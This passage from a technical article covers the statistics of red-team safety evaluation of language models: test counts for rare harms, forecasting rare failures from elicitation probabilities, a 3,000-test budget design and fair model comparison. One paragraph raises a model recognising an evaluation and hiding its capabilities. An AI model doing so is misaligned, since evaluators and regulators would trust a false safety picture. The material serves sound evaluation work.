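| Odds of the lower rate double | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A category with rate p has less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of the lower rate rise tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of the lower rate rise a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

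The last row would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The required number of tests is proportional to 1/p. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 tests, a clean result cannot double the odds when p is below about 1 in 72,000.

By contrast, for harms that occur about 1 percent of the time, a few hundred prompts are enough for a clean result to be meaningful. The calculation assumes independent prompts, and correlation raises all the numbers in the table.

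### Rare harms with severe consequences

Suppose F covers biological weapons, and the model gives real help with one in every 10,000 such requests. An evaluator running 500 tests would see no failures about 95 percent of the time. If a million similar requests came in after release, about 100 would get real help. A low failure count in such a category is almost no evidence of safety, and an adaptive rule weakens that evidence further by moving tests away from the category.

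Running more prompts of the same kind is an inefficient way to strengthen the evidence that a model is safe. Kaur proposes looking for a procedure that rarely fails against a dangerous model and rarely succeeds against a safe one. If a red-team campaign would succeed 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Prompts that succeed 0.1 percent of the time against the dangerous model and half as often against the safe one would have to fail about 4,400 times in a row to provide the same evidence. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of safe models, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

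These percentages are illustrative and hard to measure. To measure them, the evaluator must run the same campaign against a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and hides what it can do, the result from the reference model will make the campaign look more informative than it is.

A different approach is to forecast rare failures from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the harmful behaviour. Even prompts that the model almost always refuses have different probabilities, and the most dangerous ones follow a pattern. The method works as follows:

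1. Estimate the elicitation probability q of every prompt in a sample.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises with q.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

For example, suppose the most dangerous 1 percent of prompts have failure probabilities above one in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1 percent have failure probabilities above one in 10,000. The exponent of ten has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Extending the line gives thresholds of about 0.2 percent for the top 0.01 percent of prompts and 1.7 percent for the top 0.001 percent. An evaluator who saw no failure in 1,000 prompts would have reason to expect a fairly effective prompt among 100,000.

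Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of their predictions for the most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all their settings. The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72 percent of the time.

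The forecasts were also used to divide a red-team budget between two models that write attacks, one cheap and one expensive. They picked the better model in 63 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

The method would be hard to use within a budget of 3,000 tests. Most of the experiments relied on reading the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, which outside evaluators often cannot do. When Jones and colleagues estimated probabilities from sampled responses, they used at least 100 responses for each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts also have no error margins and assume that prompts after release resemble those in the test, but real attackers adapt. They are more useful as a warning that a category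 with no observed failures needs more work than as proof that it is safe.

### A design for 3,000 tests

An evaluator who wants to name the weakest category and also report on the others can divide the budget into a minimum quota, an adaptive part and a confirmation sample. Morikawa and colleagues recommended quotas for the same reason when they introduced TS-Neyman.

| Part | Tests | Procedure | Result in the six-category example |
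|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 1,200 | 200 in every category | A clean category probably has a rate below 1.5% |
| Adaptive part | 1,200 | Drop the three lowest categories, run 150 more tests in each of the others, drop the lowest, then run 375 in each finalist | About a 3% chance of naming B |
| Confirmation | 600 | New prompts in the named category only | A's rate to within about 2.6 points either way |

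By the end of the adaptive part, A and B normally have 725 tests each. The 3 percent error is higher than the 1.3 percent that the H1-balanced schedule has with all 3,000 tests, but it is half the error of equal allocation. Most of the increase comes from the confirmation sample, because the H1-balanced schedule already has a 2.3 percent error with 2,400 tests.

The evaluator can set unequal quotas. If F is the weapons category, it could get 500 tests, with 140 for each of the other five. If F then showed no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.6 percent, and the chance of naming B as the weakest category would rise only to about 4 percent.

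The confirmation sample gives an unbiased rate for the named category because its results aren't used to choose that category. It is too small to recheck the choice reliably, since if the evaluator split it into 300 tests each for A and B, B would come out ahead about 12 percent of the time. The new prompts should also come from new templates because the design effect applies to this sample too.

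For this model, the 600 tests correct a bias of only about 0.1 points, so a confidence sequence based on all the adaptive results would be a reasonable alternative. Confirmation is more valuable when there are dozens of categories, when several are nearly tied, or when testers developed their attacks during the adaptive part. The evaluator doesn't know beforehand which of these conditions will apply, and a fresh sample is easy to explain to readers who don't follow the mathematics.

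Nie and colleagues describe a more general version, in which every chosen test is paired with a second one whose result the allocation rule doesn't use. The second results give unbiased rates for all categories. But only 1,500 tests would be left to guide the H1-balanced schedule, and its error would rise to nearly 6 percent, which is no better than equal allocation. Nie and colleagues also tried a statistical correction that uses all the data. In simulations with 8 to 40 samples, it removed 82 to 98 percent of the bias, but the evaluator has to know the exact allocation rule and add random noise to its choices.

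### Comparing models with different numbers of tests

An adaptive rule may run 126 tests in F on one model and 1,042 on another. Dividing all harmful responses by all tests then gives a misleading overall rate. In the example, the H1-balanced schedule would find about 250 harmful responses in 2,996 tests, or 8.3 percent, although the average of the six true rates is 5.3 percent. A second model with the same average could get a different overall rate just because the rule divided its tests differently among the categories. The evaluator should calculate each category's rate first and then average the rates with fixed weights. With equal weights, this average has a standard error of 0.42 percentage points, close to the 0.40 under equal allocation.

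Upper limits are also a poor basis for ranking models. Suppose one model has no failures in 126 tests of F, and another has one failure in 500. Their upper limits are 2.4 and 0.95 percent, so the model with the observed failure looks safer because it had more tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing options by the rule of three can be incoherent, and that combining several such limits gives a more pessimistic result than the stated 5 percent level implies.

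It is better to test the difference in failure rates directly. Suppose one model had no failures in 126 tests and another had six in 500. This would be weak evidence that the second model is worse, because if their failure rates were equal, all six failures would still fall in the larger sample about 26 percent of the time.

To compare models fairly, the evaluator can run the same quota of prompts on every model and use only those results. The quota has to be large enough to detect the difference that matters. Detecting a fall from 12 to 6 percent takes about 280 tests per model, for an 80 percent chance of detection and a one-sided 5 percent error rate. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent by the same standard takes 3,679 tests per model, which is more than the whole budget for one model.

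Readers can check such comparisons only if the exact numbers of tests and failures in each category are public, along with what counts as one trial. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents for frontier models and found only one result that included both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials.
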